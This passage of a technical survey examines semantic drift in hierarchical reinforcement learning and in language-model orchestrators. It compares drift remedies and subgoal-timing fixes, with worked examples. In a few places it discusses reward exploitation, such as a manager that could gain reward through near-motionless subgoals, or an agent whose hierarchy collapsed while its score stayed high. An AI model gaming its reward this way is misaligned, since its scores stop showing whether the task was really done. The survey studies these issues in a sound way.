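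The grounding reward depended on how well the English message matched the photo that the caption described. It had little effect alone, but adding it to the fluency reward raised the English score by two points, and Lee and colleagues found no cases like "punk" with both rewards. Neither reward reduced the German score.

The choice of text for the fluency model mattered at least as much. Training it on image captions instead of Wikipedia raised the English score to 25.1 without grounding and to 26.2 with it. Photos can't fix the meaning of everything a manager might say. A picture could help distinguish a spearman from a swordman, but it would help little with "if attacked retreat south".

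### Teaching a student for a short time

Seeded iterated learning, Lu and colleagues' remedy, repeats a cycle of training and imitation:

1. Copy the current translators, the students, to make teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the German reward for 4,000 steps.
3. Have the first teacher translate French captions into English, and train the first student to imitate those translations for only 200 steps.
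4. Give the second student 300 steps to adapt to the first student's English, then start again.

The short imitation phase is meant to let the student learn the regular patterns in the teacher's English without its oddities. In most rounds, the student's English was more fluent than the teacher's. In the original experiment, the English score stayed level and the German score was higher than without the remedy, so the remedy did not reduce task reward.

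The evidence about meaning is weaker. A separate model used the English message to pick the right photo out of 20, and its accuracy was 21.9% before joint training and 21.7% after. Some rare words also came out as nonsense. For example, a caption about a man in a harness climbing a rock wall became "a man that the datawall of the datad". If a teacher always wrote "punk" for "child", the student could imitate that error too, because it would be perfectly regular.

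When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle and continued with ordinary joint training, the English soon deteriorated. Noukhovitch and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original success, despite extensive tuning and correspondence with the method's inventors. In their version, both scores were lower than with no remedy. Their larger network and noisier gradient estimator may explain the failure, but the method looks less dependable than it did in 2020.

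Replay, the simplest alternative, mixes the original human translations into joint training, much as Ahuja and colleagues' imitation loss did for their manager. It lowered the German score by about one point in Noukhovitch and colleagues' test. In Lu and colleagues' test, it lowered the score only when the human data was weighted more heavily. *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (2020), by Lu, Singhal and colleagues, reports that in longer runs the English collapsed suddenly after about 150,000 steps, around when the gradients from the human data and from the task began to point in opposite directions. Using replay while training the teachers prevented the collapse. Replay preserves the way the manager writes, but a worker trained on the task reward can still come to interpret the words differently.

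### Penalties and resets

The usual remedy for language models is to penalize distance from the original model:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\theta_0}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is the message, $r$ is the task reward, and $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\theta_0}$ are the trained and original models. If the original model gave a message a probability of 0.1 and the trained model gives it 0.4, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.39. With $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty lowers the message's reward by 0.14.

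*Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026) gives the exact policy that would maximize such an objective. It multiplies each message's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Two messages with the same reward therefore keep their original ratio. But if one earns 0.05 more and $\beta$ is 0.01, its ratio to the other grows by a factor of about 148. A weak penalty limits changes that bring no reward but allows most of those that do, such as the misreading of "swordman" that Jacob and colleagues suspected was helping to win games.

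In the translation game, Noukhovitch and colleagues' penalty raised the English score by about one point without lowering the German score. Lu and colleagues' version produced lower scores in both languages than using no remedy, which they attribute to a part of the penalty that rewards randomness. In both cases, the reference was a general model of English that never received the French sentence, so it could protect fluency but not meaning. A penalty on the manager's messages also doesn't prevent changes in how the worker interprets them.

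Elastic Reset instead changes the model's parameters directly. It keeps a moving average $\bar\theta$ of the parameters $\theta$, updated after every training step:

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta + \eta\,\bar\theta$$

At regular intervals, the method replaces the current parameters with this average and resets the average to the original model. In the translation game, this kept the English score as high as freezing did and lowered the German score by only 0.3 points.

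Noukhovitch and colleagues measured the final scores 4,000 updates after a reset, which may make the method look better than it is. It's also unclear why the method works. With $\eta = 0.99$, less than 1% of the average comes from parameters more than 500 updates old, yet the resets were 23,000 updates apart. If the description is exact, the average contained almost nothing of the original model, and smoothing out recent changes must have been enough to restore the English.

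The researchers also tested Elastic Reset on a language model with seven billion parameters, trained to answer technical questions. Before this training, the model solved 11.0% of a set of programming problems on its first try. After training with an ordinary penalty, it solved 7.8%. With Elastic Reset added, it still solved 11.0%, and the reward rose at least as much. This is evidence that the model kept its skills, but a reset acts on all changes to the model, not specifically on changes in meaning. The method also requires a good interval between resets, which the researchers chose by judging when the model seemed to be overfitting.

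More recent papers keep the distance penalty but differ in the reference they use. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the penalty can come to dominate training and stop the model from improving. It periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model, whereas Elastic Reset moves the model back. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses a moving average as the reference. Together with a better estimate of the distance, this raised a small model's score on olympiad mathematics from 50.8% to 53.9%, and another's on a question-answering test from 29.7% to 45.8%. These scores measure task performance, so they don't show whether words keep their meanings.

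*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in this kind of training, recommends a fixed reference when the goal is to stay close to the original model. It describes runs in which the reward rises steadily while the model moves further from the original and does worse on held-out tests.

If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, an exact update multiplies the reference model's odds of success by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 1$, a success rate of 20% rises to 40% and stays there if the reference is fixed. If the reference moves to the new model after each update, the rate continues to 65% and then 83%. A moving reference limits each step but not the total drift, so it is a poor safeguard for instructions that people need to read.

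### Does limiting drift always cost reward?

Sullivan and Koller prove that any fixed limit on drift also limits the highest reward a model can reach. They connect this result with DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose developers penalized it for mixing languages. Its reasoning became easier to read, but its performance dropped.

The theorem is less discouraging than it sounds because it counts changes in the model's answers as drift, as well as changes in its reasoning. It also measures drift by how low a probability the model assigns to what people would write, including their mistakes. By this measure, if people pushed the named button 90% of the time, a worker that always pushed it would have drifted infinitely far. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that changes in the answers alone could satisfy the theorem, but they count these as drift too because the reasoning then leads to a different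 answer. They haven't yet tested the theorem experimentally, and it doesn't show how much reward would be lost by limiting drift to a given amount. In the button game, instructions in ordinary English already earn the full reward.

### Certifying words one at a time

The remedies so far change how agents are trained. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) instead tests finished agents and removes the words they use differently from one another. In its example, a manager tells a worker to flag "high-risk" cases. If the manager means any cause for concern and the worker flags only severe cases, both can appear to follow the same policy while real threats go unflagged.

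The protocol shows both agents the same events, such as posts to moderate, and asks whether a given term applies. Each agent can assent, dissent or stay neutral, and a public record stores every verdict so that outsiders can check the result. If one assents and the other dissents, that is a contradiction. Let $k$ be the number of events on which neither agent was neutral, $c$ the number of contradictions among them, and $\hat p = c/k$. Because the sample is limited, the protocol uses the Wilson bound, an estimate of how high the true rate could plausibly be:

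$$u = \frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2k} + z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{k} + \dfrac{z^2}{4k^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{k}}$$

For 95% confidence, $z$ is 1.645. A term passes if $u$ is no higher than a chosen threshold and the agents gave comparable verdicts often enough. With 120 comparisons and a threshold of 6%, a term with two contradictions would pass because its bound is 4.9%, but a term with three would fail because its bound is 6.1%. The agents then use only the terms that passed when making decisions that matter.

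Schoenegger and colleagues state that the true contradiction rate of a certified term is below the threshold with at least the chosen confidence. This is only approximately right, because the Wilson bound is an approximation. With a 5% threshold, a term can pass after 52 comparisons without a contradiction, but a term with a true rate just above 5% would also pass this way about 7% of the time. The guarantee also applies to each term separately, so the chance of wrongly certifying at least one term grows with the size of the vocabulary.

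One test of the protocol used two copies of a three-billion-parameter language model, each fine-tuned on 150 examples to moderate content by a different standard. Their vocabulary was "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". With the threshold set at 6%, only "benign" and "sensitive" passed. On 50 new events, disagreement was 5.3% with all six terms and 2.6% with only those two.

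That figure rests on very little data. If each term was compared once per event, two terms and 50 events allow at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% means one or two contradictions. The drawback is clearer, because the agents lost "harmful" and "escalate", which a moderator can hardly do without. The experiment measured only disagreement, so it doesn't show how well the agents moderated with the remaining words.

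Simulations with six colour terms show the same trade-off. When the agents differed on some terms, certification reduced disagreement from 7.4% to 2.1% but kept an average of only 2.6 of the six terms. Even agents with identical rules kept only 3.8, because random errors and small samples disqualified the rest. When the agents drifted after certification, disagreement on the approved terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%. Repeating the test removed the affected term and brought disagreement back to about 2%. The agents could sometimes recover a rejected term if one adopted the other's usage and the term then passed a new test.

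Certification can miss disagreements that appear only when terms are combined. Two agents might agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk". The protocol also assumes that verdicts reflect what the agents will do later. A robot might correctly identify a screw in a test and still pick up the corn when told to grasp the screw, so recording a worker's actions would be safer than recording its verdicts.

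Most importantly for a manager and worker trained together, the protocol tests only whether two agents agree with each other, not whether they agree with English speakers. A pair that had swapped the meanings of "push red" and "push blue" would still agree with each other, so both phrases would pass. Detecting that kind of drift would require replacing one of the agents with a person, or with a model that had taken no part in the joint training.

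## Does this drift resemble what happens when goals are vectors?

A manager that sends vectors can't drift away from English, but such systems still have problems when both levels learn at once, and researchers studied these problems years before managers wrote sentences. The manager may learn from past data that no longer reflects how its worker behaves, or set subgoals the worker can't reach. Each subgoal may also come to cover only a single step, or the whole task. These failures help show how much of the drift in instructions comes from using words and how much from training two policies together.

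### Records of a worker that has changed

HIRO, one of the methods that HAL beat in the ball-pushing tasks, comes from Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. It controls a simulated four-legged robot, called the ant, that has to walk through a maze or move blocks to reach a target. Every $c$ steps, the manager outputs a goal $g_t$, which is the change it wants in the position of the robot's body and limbs. The worker's reward after each step is minus its distance from the target:

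$$r_t = -\lVert s_t + g_t - s_{t+1} \rVert_2$$

Between the manager's decisions, a fixed rule updates the goal to $s_t + g_t - s_{t+1}$, so the target stays in the same place while the robot moves. If a robot at position 0 on a line has the goal +4 and moves to 1, its goal becomes +3.

HIRO's manager learns from a store of past experience. Each record contains the starting state, the goal, the task reward over the next $c$ steps and the state at the end. Suppose that early in training the manager set a goal of +4, and an unskilled worker took two steps of length 1 and ended at 2. The worker later improves and gets further with the same goal, but the record still links +4 with ending at 2. The manager's environment is non-stationary because it includes the worker, whose behavior changes as it learns. FeUdal Networks learned only from new experience, which avoids outdated records but needs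 many more interactions.

HIRO keeps the old records and changes the goals in them. For each record, it looks for a goal $\tilde g$ that would make the current worker take the old actions, and it gives each candidate the score

$$-\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1} \lVert a_i - \mu(s_i, \tilde g_i) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $a_i$ is the recorded action, $\mu(s_i, \tilde g_i)$ is the action the current worker would choose in the recorded state, and $\tilde g_i$ is the candidate goal after the usual updates. The score is highest for the goal that makes the old actions most probable. HIRO tries ten candidates: the original goal, the change that occurred, and eight random goals around that change.

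In the example, suppose the current worker always covers half the remaining distance. The recorded actions, taken from positions 0 and 1, were both 1.

| Candidate goal | What the current worker would do at those positions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 4, the original | 2, then 1.5 | −0.625 |
| 2, the distance covered | 1, then 0.5 | −0.125 |
| 2.5, a random candidate | 1.25, then 0.75 | −0.0625 |

HIRO would choose a goal of 2.5, and the record would now show that this goal leads to position 2. That is nearly right, because the current worker would reach 1.875 with this goal. It would reach 3 with the original goal.

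Nachum and colleagues found that HIRO often did well without the correction, but the correction clearly helped on their two hardest tasks. They also trained the worker for two million steps and then froze it, which keeps the manager's records accurate. This worked better than HIRO on the simplest task, where the ant gathers apples, but worse on the harder navigation tasks. A frozen worker can't learn the movements it needs in places it reaches only after the freeze.

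A later comparison, in *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023), also favours HIRO's correction. On one of the ant mazes, the correction did better than hindsight relabeling, and both learned faster than a system without relabeling. The result is an average of five runs on a single maze, so it is weak evidence about other tasks.

### What fixes the meaning of a vector

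HIRO's goals keep their meaning throughout training. "Three units to the right" refers to the same place whether the worker is new or experienced, because the robot's observed position defines it. A poor worker may miss the target, but its reward still depends on the distance to that target.

FeUdal Networks has no such fixed reference, because its manager learns the space in which its goals are directions. Suppose the first number in the latent state initially rises when the character moves right. Later updates could make it rise when the character climbs a ladder instead. The goal (1, 0) would then reward climbing. A worker that still moved right would lose the reward it used to earn because the goal's definition had changed, not because the worker had misread it.

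Nachum and colleagues compared the two designs by replacing HIRO's goals with goals in a learned representation. HIRO's best policies reached the target in 99% of attempts in the maze, 92% when the ant had to push a block aside, and 66% when it had to bridge a gap. With the learned representation, the success rate was zero on all three. They attribute the difference to early training, when goals in observed positions give the worker a useful reward before the manager has learned anything about the task.

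I don't think this comparison isolates the effect of changing meanings, because a learned representation could be useless for walking even if it never changed. The comparison also favours HIRO, because a few positions already describe the ant's situation well. FeUdal Networks was built for video games, where the observed state is a screen of pixels and a target screen would be an awkward goal.

The same division runs through systems that use words:

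| | Something outside the two policies defines success at the subgoal | The meaning depends on networks that are still learning |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | HIRO: the robot's observed position | FeUdal Networks: a direction in a learned space |
| Words | HAL: a program that checks the sentence | MiniRTS with joint training: whatever response helps to win |

By this standard, HAL is closer to HIRO than to MiniRTS, although HAL and MiniRTS both use sentences.

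Even when goals have a fixed meaning, a manager can set one that differs from the result it is trying to produce. In the example above, HIRO's manager learns to set a goal of 2.5 to get the robot to 2. The managers paired with frozen robot policies adapted similarly by choosing whichever phrase made the robot act correctly. But HIRO's worker is still rewarded for getting closer to the literal target, so exaggerating the goal becomes less useful as the worker improves, whereas a frozen worker keeps misinterpreting phrases in the same way.

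### Goals the worker can't reach

A goal vector can specify a place beyond a wall or a position the worker isn't yet skilled enough to reach. When the worker fails to reach it, the manager learns little about whether the goal was worth reaching. One method, HRAC, addresses this by restricting the manager to subgoals within a set number of steps of the current state.

Srivastava and Jerath (2026) argue that this isn't enough, because a worker that can reach a place may not reach it reliably. In their example, a robot can sometimes squeeze through a narrow doorway but almost always reaches a nearby hallway junction. Their method, Stable Subgoal Selection (S3), encourages the manager to prefer the junction.

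S3 trains a separate network to predict where the worker will be when its time for a subgoal runs out. The prediction can have several peaks, such as one on each side of the doorway. S3 then measures the total variance of the predicted positions. Suppose the worker is equally likely to end up near 0 or near 4 on a line, with a variance of 0.25 around each. The variance between the two groups is 4, so the total is 4.25. If the worker always ended up near a single junction, with the same variance of 0.25 around it, the total would be 0.25.

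S3 uses this variance to compute a potential $\Phi = -\beta \times \text{variance}$, where $\beta$ sets how much reliability counts. It adds the change in potential between consecutive subgoals to the manager's reward, so the manager gets slightly more reward when its subgoals become more predictable. These additions largely cancel out over an episode, and Srivastava and Jerath intend them to speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best.

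The table compares S3 with HIRO and HRAC after five million steps, with five runs of each. S3 builds on HRAC, so HRAC, in the last column, is the closest comparison. The figures are success rates in percent, with standard errors.

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge a gap with a block | 37.4 ± 5.4 | 5.9 ± 5.9 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |
| Push a block out of the way | 18.6 ± 10.7 | 13.4 ± 10.1 | 18.0 ± 18.0 |
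| Walk through a maze | 82.7 ± 2.4 | 79.0 ± 6.7 | 83.2 ± 3.9 |

S3 has a clear advantage only on the gap task, where reliability should matter most because a block dropped in the wrong place can't be recovered. HIRO's 5.9% is far below the 66% that Nachum and colleagues reported for the same task, but they trained for up to ten million steps and counted the best policy from each run. S3's advantage might therefore shrink with longer training.

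A manager could exploit this reward by setting subgoals that require almost no movement, since a robot that stands still is very predictable. Srivastava and Jerath plotted the worker's predicted positions at three points in training on the block-pushing task. The positions clustered around the subgoal, away from the starting point, and as training went on, fewer fell in an area from which a push would permanently block the route. This suggests that the manager was not exploiting the reward in this way, though the evidence covers only one task.

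Managers that use words face the same problem. SCOPE's manager shifted towards items that its worker could make, and HERAKLES estimates the worker's chance of success before it offers a subgoal. But the robot that picked up corn when told "Grasp the screw" had a different limitation. It could grasp the screw when the manager gave the screw's position, so it was able to do the task but misinterpreted the word. HIRO can't fail in quite this way, because it has only one way to refer to a place.

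### Options that last one step or never end

HIRO's manager sets a new goal after a fixed number of steps. Option-Critic, which Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016) introduced in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, instead uses the task reward to learn both the options and when to stop each one.

The rule for stopping depends on how the current option $o$ compares with the alternatives:

$$A(s, o) = Q(s, o) - V(s)$$

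$Q(s,o)$ is the expected return from continuing with the option in state $s$, and $V(s)$ is the expected return from choosing afresh. If $A$ is negative, training makes the option more likely to stop. When the fresh choice is always the best option, $A$ can never be positive, so training can never make stopping less likely.

Bacon and colleagues reported that options tended to get shorter over time. They expected this, because an agent that chooses a new action at every step can in theory do as well as any agent with options. Klissarov and colleagues make the same point about hierarchies in general, since single actions are always enough to express the best policy. The task reward therefore gives an agent no lasting reason to keep a hierarchy, even if one would speed up learning.

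Bacon and colleagues countered the shrinking by adding a margin of 0.01 to $A$. If the best option is worth 10 and the current one 9.995, the margin raises $A$ from −0.005 to +0.005, so training favours continuing the current option.

Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017) showed in *When Waiting is not an Option* that, without any such margin, the probability of stopping quickly rose to 100% in four Atari games, so every option lasted one step. They introduced a deliberation cost, a small penalty $\eta$ for each switch. If an option continues with probability $\kappa$ after each step and the discount factor is $\gamma$, the average penalty per step is $(1-\gamma\kappa)\eta$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the penalty is $\eta$ per step for an option that always stops and about $0.11\eta$ for one that continues 90% of the time.

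With one version of the penalty set at 0.02, the score rose from 512 to 880 in *Amidar* and from 2,625 to 20,100 in *Hero*. In *Amidar*, the options also lasted longer and changed mainly at intersections, where the player has a choice to make. But the results were erratic, and another setting produced a score of 0 in *Hero*.

Options can also collapse in the opposite direction. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) describes runs in which one option ran for the entire task without stopping. The agent then has a single policy, as it would without a hierarchy. *Diversity-Enriched Option-Critic* (2020) suggests that this happens because only the best current option gets updated in each state, so it improves while the others stay unused.

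A collapsed hierarchy can still score well. *When Do Options Help?* (Liu and Jing, 2026) revisited a small four-room maze from the original Option-Critic experiments, where agents with more options had learned to reach the goal faster. Liu and Jing forced every option to stop after one step, which removes temporal abstraction. In a version of the maze with a penalty for every step, going from one option to eight reduced the expected number of steps to the goal from 963 to 122. When agents instead learned when to stop each option, it fell from 963 to 117, nearly the same reduction.

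The extra options helped because when one was wrong in a state, another was often right. Each option had usually settled on a wrong action in about three-fifths of the states, and adding options didn't improve this, but it cut the chance that all of them were wrong in the same state from 59% to 4%. In the version with a reward only at the goal, more exploration during training reduced the steps taken with a single option from 307 to 55. These results come from one small maze, and *Hero* suggests that longer options can help elsewhere, but a rising score doesn't show that a hierarchy is working as intended.

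A fixed schedule rules out both kinds of collapse, and HAL, HIRO and Ahuja's system all use one. The designer then has to choose the interval. When Srivastava and Jerath tried intervals from 5 to 100 steps in the ant maze, 10 steps worked best and learning became unstable at 50 or more.

### Written subgoals that last one turn

Language models that learn when to change their own subgoals also face this timing problem. *HiPER* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained a single model to write a decision to keep or switch its subgoal, the subgoal itself and an action at every turn. For the task "clean some cup and put it in cabinet", the subgoals might be to find a cup, clean it and put it away. The reward comes from the overall task. With a seven-billion-parameter model, HiPER succeeded on 97.4% of household tasks in the text game ALFWorld and 83.3% of shopping tasks in WebShop, a simulated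 online shop, beating the best earlier method by 6.6 and 8.3 percentage points.

HiPER's training signal for the switching decision is a close relative of Option-Critic's:

$$\hat A = (y - \beta)\left(V^H - V^L\right)$$

Here $y$ is 1 for a switch and 0 for a keep, $\beta$ is the model's current probability of switching, $V^H$ is the estimated return with a new subgoal, and $V^L$ is the estimated return with the old one. If $\beta$ is 0.3 and $V^H$ exceeds $V^L$ by 0.1, the formula gives +0.07 for a switch and −0.03 for a keep, and both values push the model towards switching. $V^H$ can also be lower than $V^L$, because it is an average over new subgoals rather than the value of the best one. Constant switching is therefore not built into the formula as it is in Option-Critic. But the formula does not include how long the current subgoal has lasted.

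Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*. With Qwen3-0.6B, a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on 55.3% of ALFWorld turns and 59.7% of WebShop turns HiPER replaced a subgoal that had lasted only one turn. Subgoals in ALFWorld lasted 1.7 turns on average.

The remedy, STAC, subtracts 0.1 from the training signal for switching subgoals if the current one has lasted only one turn, and 0.1 from the signal for keeping it if it has lasted eight or more. The rest of the training stays the same. Early replacements fell to 7.3% of turns in ALFWorld and 15.1% in WebShop. Subgoals that had lasted too long also fell, from 14.7% to 9.8% in ALFWorld and from 11.0% to 3.9% in WebShop.

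STAC directly penalizes early replacements, so their decline is expected. The success rates are better evidence that longer-lasting subgoals helped. In the table, "best" is the checkpoint with the best validation performance, and "final" is the checkpoint at the end of training. All figures are percentages averaged over three random seeds.

| Model and benchmark | HiPER: best | STAC: best | HiPER: final | STAC: final |
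|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, ALFWorld | 83.3 | 91.4 | 81.5 | 89.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, WebShop | 61.4 | 69.3 | 56.5 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, ALFWorld | 28.6 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 40.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, WebShop | 1.8 | 17.6 | 0.0 | 15.3 |

STAC did better in every comparison, but with only three seeds the margins of error are wide. For the 8.1-point gain on ALFWorld with Qwen, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 16 points. Most of that gain came from two-object tasks, where HiPER's results varied greatly between seeds.

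Hamidi and colleagues also turned off two of HiPER's own penalties that affect the decision to keep a subgoal. They acknowledge that tuning such a penalty might have produced the same improvement. They also tested only small models. The gain on ALFWorld was about four points with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and they didn't test the larger model that gave HiPER its best results.

Two further tests match what happened with Option-Critic. When Hamidi and colleagues penalized only early switching, overlong subgoals rose from 14.7% to 18.5% in ALFWorld, though that increase could be chance. Some subgoals should last only one turn, and raising both penalties from 0.1 to 0.4 reduced early replacements further, to 2.2%, but also lowered success from 91.4% to 87.5%.

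One HiPER run also shows that success rate is a poor measure of whether a hierarchy is intact. The agent ended with 81.2% validation success on household tasks, but only 1.6% of its outputs contained a decision in the required format. It had almost stopped dividing tasks into subgoals.

This evidence is about when subgoals change and doesn't settle what their words mean. In both HiPER and STAC, one model writes the subgoal and acts on it, so no separate worker can misread it. Hamidi and colleagues didn't measure whether the actions matched the subgoals. They do show that a hierarchy can collapse into single steps even when its subgoals are written in English.

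### Which failures need words?

Stale records, unreachable goals and badly timed subgoals occur whether goals are words or vectors. They arise because the worker's abilities change, or because the reward doesn't depend on keeping the hierarchy intact. Remedies for bad timing therefore carry over between the two kinds of goal, and Hamidi and colleagues describe STAC's penalties as related to the deliberation cost.

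Semantic drift can also happen when goals are vectors, but only if the vectors had a meaning before the manager and worker began to adapt to each other. The algebra of the two-button game contains only probabilities, so it would be the same if the manager sent (1, 0) and (−1, 0) instead of "push red" and "push blue". HIRO's goals are coordinates, which have such a meaning. If its worker earned the task reward instead of a reward for reaching its target, it could learn to go left when the goal pointed right, and an observer could see the mismatch. The vectors in FeUdal Networks can't drift in this sense because they have no earlier meaning to depart from.

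Other failures do depend on goals being expressed in words. A robot that responds to "stove" but not to "hot plate" has trouble with two names for one thing, which can't happen with HIRO's coordinates because they give each place only one name. Nearby coordinates also refer to nearby places, so a worker that has practised moving 3 and 5 units can probably move 4. The words "left" and "right" don't help a worker generalize in this way. Readers are also more likely to assume that they understand "build a swordman" than a list of numbers, so they can more easily overlook a change in the phrase's meaning.

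This difference affects which remedy to choose. HIRO relabels old records with the message that would make the current worker repeat its old actions. In MiniRTS, if the worker now trains spearmen when told "swordman", this method could attach "swordman" to an old record of a spearman being trained. The manager's records would then be accurate, and the manager would learn the worker's private use of the word sooner. HAL's relabeling wouldn't do this, because its checker chooses the new instruction based on what happened, not on how the worker now responds to words.

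## Does this drift resemble delegation among language models?

A language model that directs other language models has an advantage over the manager in MiniRTS, because its workers learned English from huge amounts of text before it sent them anything. Its instructions can still go wrong if training changes what it writes, or if information gets lost as messages pass from one model to the next, which can happen even when none of the models is learning.

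### What keeps the Conductor's instructions faithful?

The Conductor is probably the closest match to the MiniRTS manager, because it also learns from reward which instructions to send. It starts as Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and trains on 960 problems in mathematics, coding, general knowledge and reasoning. In each of 200 rounds, it writes 64 plans for each of four problems, and the workers carry them out. A plan's reward (1, 0.5 or 0) depends only on its final answer and its format.

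The training algorithm, GRPO, compares the plans for the same problem. A plan's advantage, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. If 48 of the 64 plans lead to the right answer and 16 to a wrong one, each successful plan gets an advantage of +0.58 and each failed one gets −1.73. Every word in a plan shares the same advantage. If the first subtask is misleading but a later worker ignores it and solves the problem, training makes the misleading subtask more likely too.

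This reward doesn't depend on whether an instruction described the problem accurately or whether the worker followed it. Nielsen and colleagues also set the penalty for distance from the original model to zero, so their training lacks the main remedy for drift in language models.

The frozen workers do create some indirect pressure towards English. In the two-button game, a frozen worker that reads messages correctly 99% of the time gives the manager a gradient of 0.49 towards English. But that worker received only the message, whereas the Conductor's first worker receives the user's question along with its subtask, and the later ones seem to receive the question too. In one printed example, the second worker has to calculate "the cost of 5 tickets at a 30% discount" without access to any earlier message. The subtask omits the ticket price, so the worker could do this only if it had the question.

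A worker that can see the question can often succeed whatever instruction it gets. If the instruction determined the outcome in only one problem out of ten, the gradient towards English would shrink from 0.49 to 0.049. The reward would also do little to push the instructions away from English.

Nielsen and colleagues' test suggests that the wording of the instructions matters little on most of their problems. They retrained the Conductor to choose only the workers and the order of work, and gave every worker the same instruction, "Solve the user question". The table shows accuracy in percent.

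| Test | Written subtasks | The same instruction for every worker |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 88.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 93.1 | 92.8 |
| RLPR (general reasoning) | 42.6 | 42.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 64.3 | 58.6 |

The first three differences are about as large as their standard errors. The written subtasks clearly helped only in programming, where a problem may come with many constraints.

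The subtasks that Nielsen and colleagues print are in ordinary English, even after training. The reward explains little of this, because the Conductor began as a language model, trained for a fairly short time, and always had four example plans with readable subtasks in its prompt. It also wrote for seven workers from several developers, so a phrase that had a peculiar meaning for only one of them would have been of limited use. The Conductor could still have learned such phrases for particular workers, because it chooses who receives each subtask.

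A subtask can be readable and still be bad. A smaller Conductor, with three billion parameters, received a problem that required only the final result, without explanations. The model copied this requirement accurately but applied it to the wrong step, so the first worker had to leave out the reasoning that the next worker was supposed to check.

In a stranger example, the user asks whether the letters a and b ever appear next to each other in a string, but the printed subtask is to count the ways of transforming one string into another. Another example also pairs a programming question with subtasks for a different question. These mismatches may be mistakes in preparing the figures, so they are weak evidence about the Conductor. But they show that somebody has to compare a subtask with the question to notice this kind of error, because each subtask makes sense by itself.

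The Conductor sometimes gives workers very little instruction. In one plan, it prompts Gemini 2.5 Pro to break the problem into subtasks and then gives the next worker the instruction "Follow the plan and assigned subtask provided by the first model". The detailed instructions therefore come from Gemini, which was not trained with the Conductor's reward.

### Which words earned the reward?

Giving every instruction in a plan the same credit makes it hard for training to correct a bad one. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) collected 84 works on training teams of language models and related topics, and recorded the smallest unit to which each gives credit. Of the 48 that had such a unit, 23 credit a whole agent, 10 a role, 8 the orchestrator, 5 a single turn and 2 a message. Only one of those last two, a method called C3,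 estimates what would have happened with a different message. Zhang selected the works by hand and warns against treating the counts as shares of the whole field.

The survey's clearest public example of a trained orchestrator is Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train its Kimi K2.5 model to direct up to 100 sub-agents across up to 1,500 steps, and raised these limits to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps with K2.6. Zhang notes that the public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code describes similar teams but doesn't disclose whether the models are trained to coordinate.

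A method called COLLATOR comes close to crediting single instructions. For each worker, the manager writes a role, a one-sentence duty, the size of model to use and a list of earlier outputs to read. During training, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLATOR*, change one of these entries and run the plan again. Suppose the duty is "Verify that each number is attached to the correct entity or unit". They replace it with the standard duty for a worker who inspects solutions, and compute

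$$\Delta R = R(\text{original plan}) - R(\text{edited plan})$$

Training makes the original duty more likely if the difference is positive and the standard duty more likely if it is negative. The rest of the plan doesn't receive this credit.

This test measures how useful an instruction was, which is not quite the same as whether the worker understood it. The reward also includes a bonus for using few tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), with a weight of 1.5. Suppose both duties lead to the right answer, but the specific one makes the workers write more, which lowers the bonus from 0.75 to 0.65. The reward then drops by 0.15, so training favours the vaguer duty.

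The effect of wording was again modest. Replacing every specific duty with a standard one lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points on three tests. Keeping the specific duties but giving them no separate credit lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points. On the smallest test, which has 254 questions, this second drop amounted to one question.

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *E³-ORCH*, give credit to larger units. Their manager proposes one milestone at a time, writes a plan of subtasks for it, and sees the results before it proposes the next. During training, the system returns to one of these decisions, tries an alternative from the same starting point, and lets the rest of the task play out again. If $k$ of the $n$ continuations after a decision succeed, the decision earns

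$$R_{\text{perf}} = 1 - \frac{B(k+1,\; 2n-k+2)}{B(k+1,\; n-k+1)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. This is the estimated probability that the decision is better than one that failed in all $n$ attempts. One success in one attempt earns 0.83 and four in four earn 0.996, whereas an ordinary average would give both a score of 1. Replacing these branching comparisons with independent runs lowered average performance by about four points in each of three groups of tasks.

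The reward still applies to a whole milestone or plan, so if a plan fails, the reward doesn't show whether a subtask was badly worded or given to the wrong worker.

| | The Conductor | COLLATOR | E³-Orch |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the manager's reward measures | Correct answer, usable format | Correct answer, few tokens, simple structure | Correct answer, low cost, well-formed plan |
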